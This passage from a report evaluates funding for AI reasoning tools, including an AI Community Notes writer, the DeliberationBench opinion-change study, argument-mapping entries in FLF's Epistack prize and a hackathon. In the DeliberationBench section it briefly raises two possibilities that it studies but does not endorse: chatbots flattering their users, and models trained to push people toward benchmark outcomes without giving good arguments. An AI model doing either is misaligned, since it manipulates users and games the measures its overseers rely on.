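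FLF also lost an experienced staff member, Ben Goldhaber, who joined Coefficient Giving in April 2026 to work on the governance of AI companies (Coefficient Giving, *Ben Goldhaber*). His new role does not focus on reasoning tools. He may still be a useful contact for former fellows, but FLF would need someone else to do his work if it ran the program again.

FLF does not appear to have announced a second cohort. In June 2026, about when a second summer program would have been choosing fellows, Sourbut and Jacobson's *Lab Leaks, Black Holes, and Eggs* announced the prize competition for AI-assisted investigation. Its planned prize pool of about $200,000 was roughly a quarter of the lowest estimate of the fellowship's stipends. FLF said on 1 October that it was "still investing in this space", so the change does not mean it had lost interest in reasoning tools.

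FLF may have been disappointed with the fellowship or lacked the staff to repeat it. It may also have become more certain about what it wanted. In 2025 it was paying people to explore a wide range of tools, while the competition was for work on one idea, the epistemic stack. Prizes suit a funder that can describe a good result in advance. If the fellowship helped FLF reach that point, it was useful in a way that counting new organizations would not measure.

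## What the fellowship's projects delivered

The fellowship's projects ranged from a bot that fact-checks posts on X to an experiment on how chatbots change people's political opinions. The bot has the largest known audience, with over 700,000 views in three weeks, and the experiment produced the most rigorous evidence. Neither showed that a fellow's tool improves people's reasoning, and no such result has turned up for the other projects.

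| Project | Purpose | Furthest result found | What was measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writer of Community Notes | Checking claims | In use on X in 2025 | Views |
| DeliberationBench | Testing AI models | Paper, data and code published by March 2026 | Changes in opinion |
| Tan's argument tool | Individual reasoning | Tried with students | Tan's own assessment of their arguments |
| Polis 2.0 | Mapping a group's opinions | Survey of about 1,000 Americans (unconfirmed) | Opinions |
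| Deliberation Markets | Group forecasting | Theory published before the fellowship | No test confirmed |
| Chord | Group decisions | Company founded afterwards (unconfirmed) | No test confirmed |

If the fellows had 15 to 30 projects in total, the six in the table are a fifth to two-fifths of them. The status of the others is unconfirmed.

### The AI writer of Community Notes

Nathan Young and Robert Gordon built a bot that drafts Community Notes, the corrections shown on posts on X. Volunteers write these notes and decide which to display, whereas on most social media outside fact-checkers write the corrections and a moderation team chooses among them. In July 2025, X began to accept notes written by AI, but human raters still decided which notes to display. A month earlier, the research paper *Scaling human judgment in Community Notes* (2025) had already described how such a system could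 work and what might go wrong.

Young's post *World's First AI Community Note* explains how the bot worked:

1. X sends the bot a post after enough users have requested a note on it.
2. Perplexity's Sonar Pro, an AI model that searches the web, finds relevant articles and summarizes them with citations.
3. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, decides whether the post needs a note and drafts one.
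4. Claude checks that the page cited in the draft supports it, because language models often invent web addresses.
5. Claude rejects the draft if the post was sarcastic or rhetorical, if the draft says that something did not happen, or if it mostly agrees with the post.
6. The bot submits the remaining drafts to X, where human raters judge them.

The rule against saying that something did not happen exists because the bot gets only a few search results, which may omit a real event. When rumors spread that Donald Trump had died, for example, the bot was supposed to avoid calling them false. According to its instructions, a better note would say that he had been seen golfing on 29 August 2025 and link to the source.

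#### How raters approve a note

X does not use a simple majority vote. Its algorithm tries to separate a note's general helpfulness from its appeal to one political side. In simplified form, it assumes that

rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

The algorithm estimates these quantities from a large number of past ratings and displays a note if its helpfulness score is high enough.

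Suppose ten left-leaning raters and two right-leaning raters judge a note, and all are equally generous. The baseline is 0.5, left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters have +1. If everyone on the left gives the note 1 and everyone on the right gives it 0, its average rating is 0.83. But a slant of −0.5 fully explains these ratings, so the note's helpfulness score is zero. A second note that gets 0.8 from everyone has a lower average but a helpfulness score of 0.3, so it is more likely to appear.

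The algorithm also pulls every helpfulness score toward zero, and it takes many ratings to overcome this. A good note that few people rate will therefore stay hidden.

#### The first note and its audience

Young wrote that the project had launched the world's first AI-generated community note and that a lead engineer at X had credited it. More precisely, he claimed it was the first AI-written note to win public approval. Automated notes existed before the project. Fortune (2025) reported that a bot-like account had submitted more than 43,000 notes about cryptocurrency scams between 2021 and March 2025, though only 3.1% went live. The fellows' bot had a harder task because it had to research whatever subject users asked about.

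The 700,000 views came from the first note and "several" others. They are good evidence that the bot reached people outside the fellowship, but a view does not mean that someone read or believed the note. Young called the bot "mediocre" and said he had added the stricter filters because too many poor notes were getting through. He did not publish an acceptance rate, so it is hard to tell whether the bot was reliable or only had a few successes on popular posts.

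The grant probably made a big difference to the fellows but a small one to Community Notes. Young doubted they would have done the work without money from the Future of Life Foundation and Jaan Tallinn, a separate donor. But CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (November 2025) reported that eight AI accounts were using X's official system for AI writers, so someone else would probably have produced the first approved note within weeks or months.

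#### Are AI notes better than human ones?

The best evidence comes from research on other bots. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), from the American think tank R Street, covers 24 AI accounts that wrote 31,464 notes between September 2025 and March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. Most notes never got enough ratings for a verdict. Among those that did, raters approved 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes.

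A second study seems at first to show the opposite. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested a bot they had built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The bot wrote 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026, and they compared these with human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13.07% of the bot's notes and 18.02% of the human notes.

The human success rate in the MIT study was about twice the rate in R Street's, likely because the studies covered different posts. AI writers can work only on posts that enough users have flagged, while humans can write about anything and submit many notes on cryptocurrency spam. Some of the advantage R Street found for AI may therefore come from having more promising posts to correct.

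The MIT bot was also at a disadvantage because it had to wait for users to flag a post. On posts that had both human notes and a note from the bot, about two-thirds of the human notes came first. The typical human note received 51 ratings and the typical AI note 22, and the algorithm penalizes notes with few ratings.

To get around this, Li and Bakker analyzed 108,169 individual ratings. In their statistical model, the bot's advantage on a 0 to 100 scale was about 10 points among politically neutral raters, 9.5 among left-leaning raters, and only about 1 among right-leaning raters. The small advantage among right-leaning raters limits how much the bot's popularity can help it, because a note needs support from both sides to appear.

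They also recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The bot's notes had a slightly higher average helpfulness score than the volunteers' notes, 0.21 against 0.18. A few more of the bot's notes would have passed the threshold for display, but this could easily have been chance. The study suggests that a good bot can write notes at least as well as the average volunteer. Because the researchers were testing their own bot, it would be useful for someone else to repeat the study.

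#### Unnecessary and false notes

AI writers are worse than human writers at recognizing when a post doesn't need a note. In R Street's data, half of the "not helpful" ratings on AI notes included the complaint that the post did not need a note, compared with 42% for human notes. One AI writer correctly identified where a meme character came from but did not recognize that the post was a joke. Young had found the same weakness in the fellows' bot and tried to fix it with his sarcasm filter.

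Unnecessary notes take up time that volunteers could spend rating something else. Even so, AI notes needed 304 ratings for each one displayed, compared with 908 for human notes. R Street estimated that X would display about 6,200 more AI notes if volunteers got through the backlog of 7,040 under-reviewed ones. That estimate is probably too high, because it depends on the neglected notes being as good as the ones people chose to rate, and volunteers may have skipped some because they were dull or unnecessary.

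Raters' approval is also different from accuracy. CJR described a bot that wrongly claimed a video of a 2025 protest in Boston was from 2017. The approval system worked as designed, and raters never approved the note. But screenshots of the draft spread and misled people, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted. Hiding drafts from everyone except raters would not solve this, since raters can take screenshots too.

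Some evidence suggests that displayed notes affect what people do. CJR cited a study which found that posts with a visible note got fewer reposts and likes, and one of the study's researchers said that earlier notes were likely to have more effect. However, people might stop sharing a post to avoid embarrassment and still believe it. So far AI has not made approval much faster. According to R Street, the median time from writing a note to its first verdict was 6.0 hours for AI-written notes and 6.3 hours for human-written ones.

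#### Community Notes in 2026

AI writers went from a novelty to a large part of Community Notes in less than a year. Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, counted 174 helpful notes among the leading bot's 1,143 by mid-November (15%), compared with 105 of 443 for the leading human (24%). In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator, a publication about digital deception. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* reported that X has also tested a feature that lets human contributors ask an AI for a first draft.

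X gives contributors random pseudonyms, so outsiders usually can't tell who runs which bot. The fellows' bot may be one of the eight, or it may have stopped running long ago. Young planned to raise money for an organization that would improve the bot and bring the Community Notes algorithm to other platforms, but it is unclear whether he did.

Having eight bots write half the notes is also a risk, because raters can reject biased notes but can't fill gaps in coverage. If all eight bots search mainly English-language news, false claims in other languages may get less attention as human volunteers lose interest. A funder could do more good by paying for a bot that covers neglected languages than for another that covers American politics.

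### DeliberationBench

Chatbots can change people's political opinions, but people disagree about which opinions are right. That makes it hard to judge whether a chatbot is informing its users or manipulating them. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposed comparing a chatbot's influence with the effect of a deliberative poll.

In a deliberative poll, organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials and bring them together in small groups. The participants discuss the issues and question experts who disagree with each other, then answer the survey again. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s. It is attractive as a standard because people can accept the process as fair without agreeing on where opinion should end up.

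Suppose deliberation makes people more favorable to new nuclear plants and less favorable to a monthly cash grant for every adult. A chatbot that moves its users in the same directions scores well on the benchmark, while one that makes them more favorable to both scores worse, regardless of which policies are best.

#### The experiment

Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered 12 topics, including taxes, voting and energy, and half the topics were about how chatbots should behave. The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans online and asked each about the proposals in one topic, before and after a conversation with one of six popular AI models. Three-quarters were assigned to discuss that topic with the model, and the rest to discuss travel.

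The conversations lasted ten minutes on average. Afterwards, 44% of the people who had discussed the topic said their views had changed. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average participant's answers moved by 0.94 points on the general political questions and 1.30 points on the chatbot questions. Some of this movement is noise, since people often give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice.

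Across the proposals, opinions tended to move in the same direction as they had in the deliberative polls. The relationship was statistically significant for the political questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01). The researchers found no such relationship among people who had talked about travel, which suggests that discussing the topic was responsible. However, the travel group was only a third as large, so its noisier results could have hidden a weak relationship.

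#### Where chatbots and deliberation differed

In the original polls on political issues, deliberation narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points, but the chatbot conversations left it almost unchanged. The overall spread of opinions increased slightly after the chatbot conversations, though the difference from the travel group was not statistically significant.

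Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may flatter their users more than a political opponent would, but they did not test this. Another possible explanation is that people in a deliberative poll meet each other. A Republican who spends a weekend with reasonable Democrats may become more moderate for reasons largely unrelated to new information. If so, a better chatbot would not reproduce the effect, and tools that bring people together would be more useful.

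The researchers found no reliable differences between the six models in how they changed opinions, but only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could have missed a moderate bias in one model on one subject. A company or regulator worried about a particular model would need a much larger sample.

#### Is this a measure of reasoning?

Of the projects in the table, DeliberationBench came closest to measuring whether AI helps people think. It had a control group, a plan registered in advance and a standard chosen before the researchers saw the results. But it measured how participants' opinions changed, and people can reach a sensible opinion for bad reasons. Testing whether participants understood the proposals better, or could explain the opposing view fairly, would have been more direct.

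The researchers warn against training models to score well on the benchmark. A model could learn to push people toward the results of old polls without giving them good arguments. Models may also have already seen the results, since the polls are several years old and their findings are public. New deliberative polls would avoid this, but they are expensive. Poll results also go out of date as circumstances change, which is why the researchers left out immigration.

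The benchmark also tested existing chatbots, not a new tool. It resembles the public evaluations that Coefficient Giving hoped would encourage AI companies to compete on honesty and good reasoning. The Future of Life Foundation can claim only part of the credit, because the Institute for Humane Studies also funded the project, as did the Cosmos Institute and FIRE through a joint grant.

### Polis 2.0

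Polis, an open-source tool that existed before the fellowship, helps large groups find points of agreement. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. They can't reply to each other, which makes it harder for a few angry people to dominate.

The software turns the votes into a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It then uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the main patterns of disagreement and place each person on a two-dimensional map. People who vote alike end up near each other, and a clustering algorithm divides them into groups.

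Polis can then look for statements that are popular in every group. One way to score a statement is to multiply together the shares of each group that agree with it. Suppose there are 900 people in one group and 100 in another:

| Statement | Agreement in large group | Agreement in small group | Overall agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 83% | 0.18 |
| B | 70% | 65% | 69.5% | 0.455 |

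Statement A would easily win a majority vote, but B scores higher because both groups support it. Polis uses the same principle as Community Notes but applies it to opinions about what to do.

Polis 2.0, the version associated with the fellowship, reportedly included a survey of about 1,000 Americans. A random sample of that size would estimate overall support to within about 3 percentage points. For a group of 150 people within it, the margin would be about 8 points, or larger if each person voted on only some of the statements. Such a survey could find broad agreement but might give misleading results for small groups, whose views a majority vote often fails to reflect.

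Even an accurate map of opinion is not evidence that people reason better. A simple test would be to show the map to a random half of the participants, then ask everyone to guess what the other groups think about statements not on the map. If those who saw the map guessed better, they would have learned something about their opponents. A harder test would be whether they could then agree on a policy.

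### Deliberation Markets

Deliberation Markets was an attempt to get people to share their reasons as well as their probabilities. The price in a prediction market shows what traders believe but not why. If the price of a contract on a banking crisis suddenly doubles, a minister has to guess whether traders have learned something important or are copying each other.

The theory came before the fellowship. In *Tell Me Why*, Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025) argued that no known system rewarded people for explaining their beliefs. They thought economists had overlooked the problem because standard models often assume that each person's evidence is independent of everyone else's.

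A small example shows why that assumption matters. Two forecasters start at 50%, and each raises their estimate to 80% after reading one article. If they read different articles with independent evidence, each article multiplies the odds by four, so the combined odds are 16 to 1, or about 94%. If they read the same article, the combined estimate should still be 80%. Both forecasters report 80% in either case, so an observer can learn which combined estimate is right only from their explanations.

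#### Turning reasons into a probability

One way to build such a market is to have a language model read each explanation and update a shared forecast. After the event, the market pays each contributor according to how much their explanation reduced the forecast's squared error.

Suppose the market pays $100 for each full point of improvement, and an explanation moves the forecast from 60% to 75%. If the event happens, the contributor earns

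$100 × (0.4² − 0.25²) = $9.75.

If the event doesn't happen, the contributor loses $20.25. They should therefore expect a profit only if they think the true probability is above 67.5%, halfway between the two forecasts. The sponsor's costs are also limited. Each contributor starts from the forecast the last one left, so the total payout depends only on the first and final forecasts. Starting from 60%, it can't exceed $36.

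A serious weakness of this design is that it rewards contributors for moving the forecast to the right place, not for giving honest reasons. Someone who privately knows that a merger will go ahead could invent a convincing story about the companies' finances and make as much money as someone with real evidence. The probability would be accurate, but a minister who relied on the explanation would be misled. A working version would need to check the evidence or let other contributors profit by exposing false claims.

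There are no confirmed results from a live deliberation market with real participants. A useful trial would give the same questions to a deliberation market and an ordinary prediction market, then compare the accuracy of their forecasts. It should also test whether decision-makers who read the explanations make better choices than those who see only a price, since the main advantage of a deliberation market is that it provides reasons.

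### Chord

Chord, a tool for group decisions, reportedly led to a company. If so, someone thought the idea was worth continuing after the stipend ended, but a company may survive for a while on investors' money even if few groups find its tool useful.

Even satisfied customers may not be making better decisions. Psychologists have a good way to test this. They give each member of a group different information about several options, so that the best option is obvious only if the members share what they know. Groups often fail because they spend most of their time on facts that everyone already has.

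A researcher could give the same problem to groups using Chord and to groups using an ordinary chatbot and a shared document. The test would take an afternoon and the problem has a correct answer, so the study would fit easily into a 12-week fellowship. It would not show whether Chord works among people who want different things, such as two departments competing for the same budget. Their members may have good reasons to keep information to themselves, and a tool that merely prompts them to share it will not help much.

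## Prizes and hackathons for AI-assisted investigation

In June 2026 the Future of Life Foundation (FLF) held the Epistemic Case Study Competition, or "Epistack", which offered awards of $5,000 to $50,000 for AI-assisted ways of investigating difficult questions. The competition paid only for work its judges could already inspect, whereas FLF's fellows received their stipends before anyone knew what they would build.

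Because entrants work unpaid until the judging, a prize favors people who already have a half-built tool over people with only a good idea. Judges also have limited time, which encourages entrants to build tools that make a good impression in an hour rather than tools whose benefits take months to appear.

### The epistemic stack

FLF thinks excellent investigations are rare mainly because they take so much time and patience. Its examples in *Judging Criteria* include Elisabeth Bik, who has exposed doubtful images in scientific papers, and the Society Library, which mapped the arguments over the fate of California's last nuclear power plant. AI can now do much of the searching and sorting this work requires. But existing AI research tools mostly produce answers for one person, so the next person with the same question has to start again.

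The epistemic stack is FLF's plan for making investigations reusable. Its three layers are easiest to explain with one of the competition's questions, whether eggs are good to eat.

*Ingestion* breaks sources into separate claims and records who made each one, when and in what context. If a newspaper and a medical journal make the same claim in different words, the software should recognize that it is one claim.

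*Structure* shows how the claims relate. A study finding that people who eat more eggs have more heart attacks supports the claim that eggs are harmful. The possibility that these people also eat more bacon weakens that inference. The structure should also separate questions that people tend to confuse, such as whether eggs raise cholesterol and whether they shorten lives.

*Assessment* is deciding what to believe or what to investigate next. At this layer, software might flag that three apparently separate studies used the same patients, or identify the one disagreement that, if resolved, would change the overall answer.

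The layers are kept separate mainly so that people who disagree could share the first two. An egg producer and a vegan campaigner might use the same map of the evidence and reach their own verdicts. In practice the separation can't be complete. Someone who records a finding as "eggs raise cholesterol", when the study said they raise it slightly in some people, has already influenced the verdict. Both sides would therefore need a way to challenge a claim's wording as well as its rating.

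FLF hopes to use the tools in its own strategy and says good ones could move millions of dollars a year. The competition therefore had at least one likely user from the start, unlike most of the fellowship's projects.

### Three questions with different difficulties

FLF chose the origin of COVID-19 because people have already investigated it in unusual depth and still disagree. In early 2024, Saar Wilf, the founder of the analysis company Rootclaim, debated Peter Miller with $100,000 at stake. Wilf argued that the virus had leaked from a laboratory, and Miller argued that it had spread from animals. After 15 hours, both judges ruled for Miller. According to Astral Codex Ten, each judge received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. Few people could spend that long on a question, and most people without a scientific background would struggle to follow the debate.

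Even careful people who looked at the same evidence got wildly different answers. Six Bayesian analyses of the debate's evidence spanned 23 orders of magnitude, meaning that the highest answer was about 10²³ times the lowest. A Bayesian analysis starts with the odds of one explanation against another and multiplies them by a ratio for each piece of evidence:

final odds = starting odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × …

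Each ratio is how many times more likely the evidence would be under the first explanation than under the second. Because the analyst multiplies the ratios, modest disagreements can become enormous. Suppose five reports each favor an animal origin by a ratio of ten. If they are independent, together they multiply the odds by 100,000, but if all five rely on the same hospital records, they should multiply the odds by only ten. A tool that detected the shared records would reduce the disagreement by a factor of 10,000.

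The second question was whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at the physics laboratory CERN, could create a black hole that destroys the Earth. FLF considers the question essentially settled, but the answer depends on a lot of physics that most people have to take on trust. A good tool should show which parts of the argument matter most and which are weakest.

The question about eggs has almost the opposite problem. It is so vague that much of the work is finding out what to ask, since the answer may depend on who is eating the eggs and what they would eat instead. FLF included it because many everyday questions are similarly vague.

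The variety of questions makes it harder to win with a tool designed for one kind of dispute. FLF also told entrants it would judge their work against other difficult cases. But none of the three questions gives judges a simple way to score accuracy. The answer to the first is disputed, everyone already knows the answer to the second, and the third needs refining before it has an answer. FLF could have added a few old controversies that later evidence settled, and given entrants only the documents available at the time. This would have shown whether a tool makes people more accurate, though the AI models might have learned the answers in training.

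### What the judges looked for

FLF judged entries on seven criteria. The first was whether an entry helps a thoughtful person reason better about a case. The others were whether the method works on other questions, other people can build on the results, the entry improves with better AI or more computing power, its workings are clear, it withstands attempts to mislead, and it offers new insight. A strong entry did not have to do well on all seven.

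| Tier | Award | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative | $35,000–50,000 | Changes how people should build the next generation of tools |
| Strong | $15,000–35,000 | A notable improvement on existing methods |
| Promising | $5,000–15,000 | A mild improvement, or partial work with useful insights or components |

FLF told its judges to try each tool on a question they personally wanted to answer, and to prefer a rough prototype with a clear method to a polished product with an obscure one. Entrants could submit as much code and data as they liked, but could expect judges to read only about ten pages of it.

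Before scoring an entry, the judges were also supposed to find out what an ordinary AI research product could do. A judge might ask such a product whether an egg a day raises the risk of heart disease, then ask the entrant's tool the same question. This is a much better standard than whether a demonstration looks impressive, because it forces entrants to improve on something people can already buy.

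But a judge who knows which answer came from which tool may favor the more interesting one. Judges may also be unusually good at using complicated tools. It would be more reliable to randomly assign readers to either the ordinary AI report or the entrant's map, give everyone the same amount of time, and then test them, for example by asking them to identify the most important evidence or say how a new study should change the conclusion. A funder could afford to do this for a few finalists.

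The standard also rises over time, so an entry that beat the best commercial product in July 2026 might be worse than the best product available a year later. FLF partly allowed for this by rewarding methods that benefit from better models. A data format that many tools can share may stay useful for longer than clever instructions for one model.

### Who could afford to enter

Entrants had 45 days between the announcement on 4 June and the deadline on 19 July. Those who wanted early feedback had to submit a plan or partial version by 21 June. One reader of the announcement had considered taking a short sabbatical to work on such a project, but said the deadline was too soon.

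Starting an entry from scratch made little financial sense. Roughly 200 people joined the competition's Slack group. If only half of them had entered, a $200,000 pool would have paid an average of $2,000 each, while the fellowship's stipends would have come to about $13,000 to $27,000 over the same number of days. For someone who needed the money, entering would have made sense only with an unusually good chance of winning or some other reason to do the work.

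FLF offered one such reason, the possibility of further funding. It said continued support "may be the real prize" for the strongest entrants, with terms to be agreed case by case. It would also accept partial solutions. Entrants could submit a written method, a prototype or a shared data format, and could work on just one layer of the stack. FLF was also open to critiques of promising approaches, though it did not expect one to win a large prize. Critiques are useful to reward because builders rarely have much reason to publicize the weaknesses of their own approach.

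FLF announced more than $200,000 in awards on 1 October. It had said that it preferred a few large prizes to many small ones, might not award the top prize, and would expand the pool if it received enough strong work. Awarding the whole amount suggests that the judges found plenty of work they thought deserved a prize. The total does not show how good the best work was, because it could consist of a few awards near $50,000 or about 40 at the minimum.

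### One winning method and the black hole question

Bruce Lewis won $5,000, the smallest possible award, for a project built around his website, HowTruthful. *$5,000 and other good things I got from FLF's Epistack contest* (Lewis, 2026) quotes the judges' comments and describes what he did next. He published his entry as *Copy of my FLF epistemic case study competition*, which explains how the method works.

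HowTruthful gives every statement its own page, with a rating from 1 to 5 and lists of arguments for and against. Each argument links to another page with the same layout. Argument maps usually show statements in circles joined by arrows, which becomes hard to read with hundreds of statements. Lewis wanted people to look at one statement at a time.

Entering all the statements by hand is tedious, so Lewis wrote instructions that an AI agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, can follow:

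1. The agent reads a document or the contents of a YouTube video and divides it into short statements. For videos, it links to the moment when someone made the claim.
2. It rewrites each statement so that it makes sense alone. "It looks blue" becomes "The sky looks blue".
3. It records which statements support or oppose which others.
4. The user imports the result into HowTruthful, where each unrated statement starts at 3, meaning "debatable".
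5. The user follows the links down to statements that they can judge, rates those, and works back up to the main question.

In FLF's terms, AI does the ingestion and structure, and a person does the assessment.

Lewis applied this method to the statement that the LHC will not create a black hole that destroys the Earth. A much simplified map of the argument, written here as an illustration, might look like this:

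- **For:** Natural cosmic-ray collisions show that black holes from the LHC would be harmless.
  - **Against:** Black holes from cosmic rays would fly through the Earth, but slower ones from the LHC might stay.
    - **Against:** Dense stars would stop even the fast ones, and these stars have survived.
- **For:** A tiny black hole would evaporate almost immediately.
  - **Against:** Nobody has observed a black hole evaporating.

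A user might begin at the bottom of the first branch. If the evidence from dense stars convinces them, they rate that statement 5. The objection about slow black holes now looks weak, so they give it a 2 and raise the cosmic-ray argument to 4. They leave the evaporation argument at 3. They can still rate the main statement highly, because the first branch does not depend on evaporation. They have learned that the case for safety would survive if the theory of evaporation turned out to be wrong.

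#### What the map can miss

The result depends heavily on how the AI words each statement. If it had written only that cosmic rays often hit the Earth, the user would have rated the statement 5, because it is plainly true. The objection about slow black holes makes that statement less relevant to the LHC but not false, and a single rating for truthfulness has no obvious way to show the difference.

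A five-point scale is also too coarse for catastrophic risks. Someone who thought the LHC had a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the Earth might reasonably rate the statement about its safety as true. But with a population of 8 billion, the expected death toll would be 8 million. For this kind of decision, people need to distinguish 99.9% from 99.9999999%, so a map should probably record probabilities for the claims that matter most.

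Rating statements by hand could also become a bottleneck. If each statement has three others beneath it, a map with four levels below the main question contains 121 statements. A fifth level brings the total to 364, which would take about six hours to rate at one minute each. Lewis warned that his map of the COVID-19 debate was large and would take a while to explore. An AI could help by finding the few statements most likely to change the answer, while leaving the final ratings to the user.

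Lewis left the ratings to people because he thinks the point of scrutinizing an argument is to judge it oneself. He also kept AI out of the website because people might suspect a single built-in AI of biasing the first draft of an argument. Instead, users choose their own agent and can inspect or change its instructions. This helps with one kind of bias, but the agent can still leave out an important objection, and a user who sees only the finished map can't easily notice the omission.

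#### Combining maps

HowTruthful comes closest to FLF's idea of reusable investigations when a user imports a second map. Lewis suggests first importing the map of the judges' decisions in the COVID-19 debate, then his larger map of the debate itself. The site joins statements that appear in both maps, so a user who has already rated a claim about an early case does not have to rate it again when it appears in another argument.

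Lewis describes this as matching the same statement, so it probably works less well when people word a claim differently. For example, it might not match "Eggs raise cholesterol" with "Eating eggs increases cholesterol." This is one of the main problems FLF wanted the ingestion layer to solve. Language models are good at recognizing paraphrases, but they would have to avoid merging claims that differ in a small but important way, such as whether an effect applies to everyone or only to people with diabetes.

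Lewis also used HowTruthful to argue that he deserved a prize. He copied FLF's judging criteria into the site, added arguments that his entry met them, and invited judges to change the ratings. He left the last part of the criteria "debatable" because he thought it would be presumptuous to rate it himself. The map made his case easier to inspect, but he had chosen most of the arguments. Companies and campaigners could do the same with much less candor, and a neat map of one side's case may look more impartial than an essay.

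### What the award changed

The judges called HowTruthful charming and minimal in places but disagreed about its interface. They also wanted "a bit more meat on the backend", so that it could become a tool for many users instead of a personal one. Lewis took this feedback to confirm that the interface was the most important part. That reading is generous, given that the judges were divided, but he also acted on their criticism.

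After the contest, Lewis let paying users publish a private opinion and all the arguments beneath it with one click. He also changed the site so that someone who rates another person's public argument gets a linked copy they can edit. These changes could help groups find where they disagree, but Lewis doesn't say how many people use them.

HowTruthful existed before the award. In the video *How I got so excited about HowTruthful*, Lewis says his interest began when he noticed, 10 or 15 years earlier, that people on internet forums hardly ever change their minds. Prizes favor people like him, who have a working product and enough enthusiasm to continue without a grant.

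The contest seems to have changed what Lewis built. He had previously rejected every idea for adding AI because he did not want people to outsource their judgment. FLF's distinction between structuring an argument and assessing it persuaded him that AI could structure arguments without assessing them. Influencing a project this way costs a funder little, and the same could have happened to entrants who won nothing. Lewis also gained a clearer way to describe the site and a group of people to discuss it with. He does not mention an offer of further funding.

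### The AI for Epistemics Hackathon

Manifund and Elicit's hackathon shortened the process from 45 days to eight hours. It probably took place in early 2025, since one participant used GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released that February. Even if all 40 or so participants worked the full eight hours, the $10,000 in prizes came to about $31 per hour of work.

In an opening speech, one of the organizers told participants that the key challenge was to find out whether a tool improves people's thinking or is just a fun interface with knobs to play with. Eight hours is long enough to build such an interface but too short to find out whether it improves thinking. The comments in Manifund's report, mostly by co-organizer Austin Chen, show how often this was a problem.

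| Entry | What it did | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| News question generator | Wrote forecasting questions about the web page a user was reading | Convenient, but unclear whether the questions were good |
| Symphronesis | Marked the passages in a LessWrong post that commenters disputed | Attractive, but the site already had many such features |
| Grant screener | Looked for promising proposals on Manifund | Useful idea, doubtful scores |
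| Paper checker | Looked for errors serious enough to justify retraction | Fun to use, and tested on 100 papers |
| ACI | Added simulated people to a group looking for consensus | Most ambitious, but had no working live demo |
| Keystroke log and prompt library | Suggested predictions about a user's current projects | Interesting, but hard for other people to adopt |
| Debate analyzer | Looked for the main disagreements between two *New York Times* columnists | No real working demo, and uncertain appeal |
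| Critical chatbot | Told GPT-4.5 to push back on what the user said | Ready to use immediately |
| Decision table | Compared options using weighted factors | Good layout, but its builder was unimpressed by the AI's suggestions |

The decision table shows how AI can make reasoning easier to check without doing all of it. A language model suggests options, factors and weights, and ordinary software calculates the scores. Suppose someone choosing a flat gives cost a weight of 60% and the commute 40%. Flat A scores 8 for cost and 3 for the commute, which gives a total of 6.0. Flat B scores 5 and 9, which gives 6.6. If the weight on cost rises to 80%, A scores higher, by 7.0 to 5.8. The user can check the arithmetic, but the weights determine the answer, so accepting the model's weights without thinking means letting it make the decision.

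Elicit's Andreas Stuhlmüller said he needed the grant screener, and Chen considered offering a bounty to anyone who could solve the problem well. Such a bounty might be a better use of prize money than an open hackathon, because the funder could compare the software's choices with its own past decisions and would quickly notice if the tool stopped being useful.

The event did little to bring in newcomers. Chen said it would be hard to think of people more central to the field than the participants. They included Lukas Finnveden, whose essays helped make the case for the field. Bringing them together was useful for exchanging ideas, but many would probably have worked on similar tools anyway. Chen said afterward that plenty of the project ideas on the organizers' list remained unexplored.

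Symphronesis and the paper checker both have published code, so other people can modify them. It is unconfirmed whether anyone kept using them. The keystroke log was more likely to survive in some form because its builder had made it for his own daily work, but for the same reason Chen doubted that it would suit anyone else.

#### The paper checker

Panda Smith of Elicit helped build the paper checker, which used language models to look for serious errors in a paper's reasoning and ignored clues such as its reputation. Smith had expected the system to find a few bad papers and was surprised by how many it seemed to find.

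Chen praised the team for running the checker on 100 papers instead of showing one or two successes. This was unusually careful for a hackathon, but the choice of papers matters more than the number. If one published paper in 100 deserves retraction, a random sample of 100 would contain about one. Testing the checker on that sample could roughly estimate how often it wrongly flags good papers, but would give almost no information about how many bad ones it catches. To measure that, the team would need many papers with known errors.

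False accusations are a serious problem when most papers are sound. Suppose the checker examines 10,000 papers, of which 100 have errors that justify retraction. If it catches 80 of these but also flags 10% of the other 9,900, only about 7% of the 1,070 flagged papers would deserve retraction. A long list of flagged papers could therefore mean that many papers have serious errors or that the checker makes many mistakes.

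A reader who commented on Manifund's report found a clear case of the second problem. The checker gave an apparently sound paper a 90% retraction score because it treated the paper's date, 12 December 2024, as being in the future. A second attempt gave 85%. Giving the model today's date would probably fix this error. More generally, such a score is a reason to read a paper carefully, but it isn't enough to judge the paper's authors.

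### Prizes for essays

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran a competition in 2024 for essays on the automation of wisdom and philosophy. *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* lists the awards, including $4,000 to Chris Leong for essays on training wise AI systems and $3,000 to Gabriel Recchia for *Should we just be building more datasets?* Ten runners-up received $500 each.

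Essays suit this subject better than an eight-hour build would. A team can't do much to automate wisdom until it has some idea of what wisdom is and how to recognize it, and people can write about that without money for software. The judges adjusted the planned prize amounts based on their view of the entries and published both praise and criticism for all fourteen winning submissions. The criticism may be more useful to later builders than the ranking. A convincing essay can still describe a method that fails in practice, so a small grant to test the best proposal would have been a natural next step.

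## Grants for AI in public deliberation

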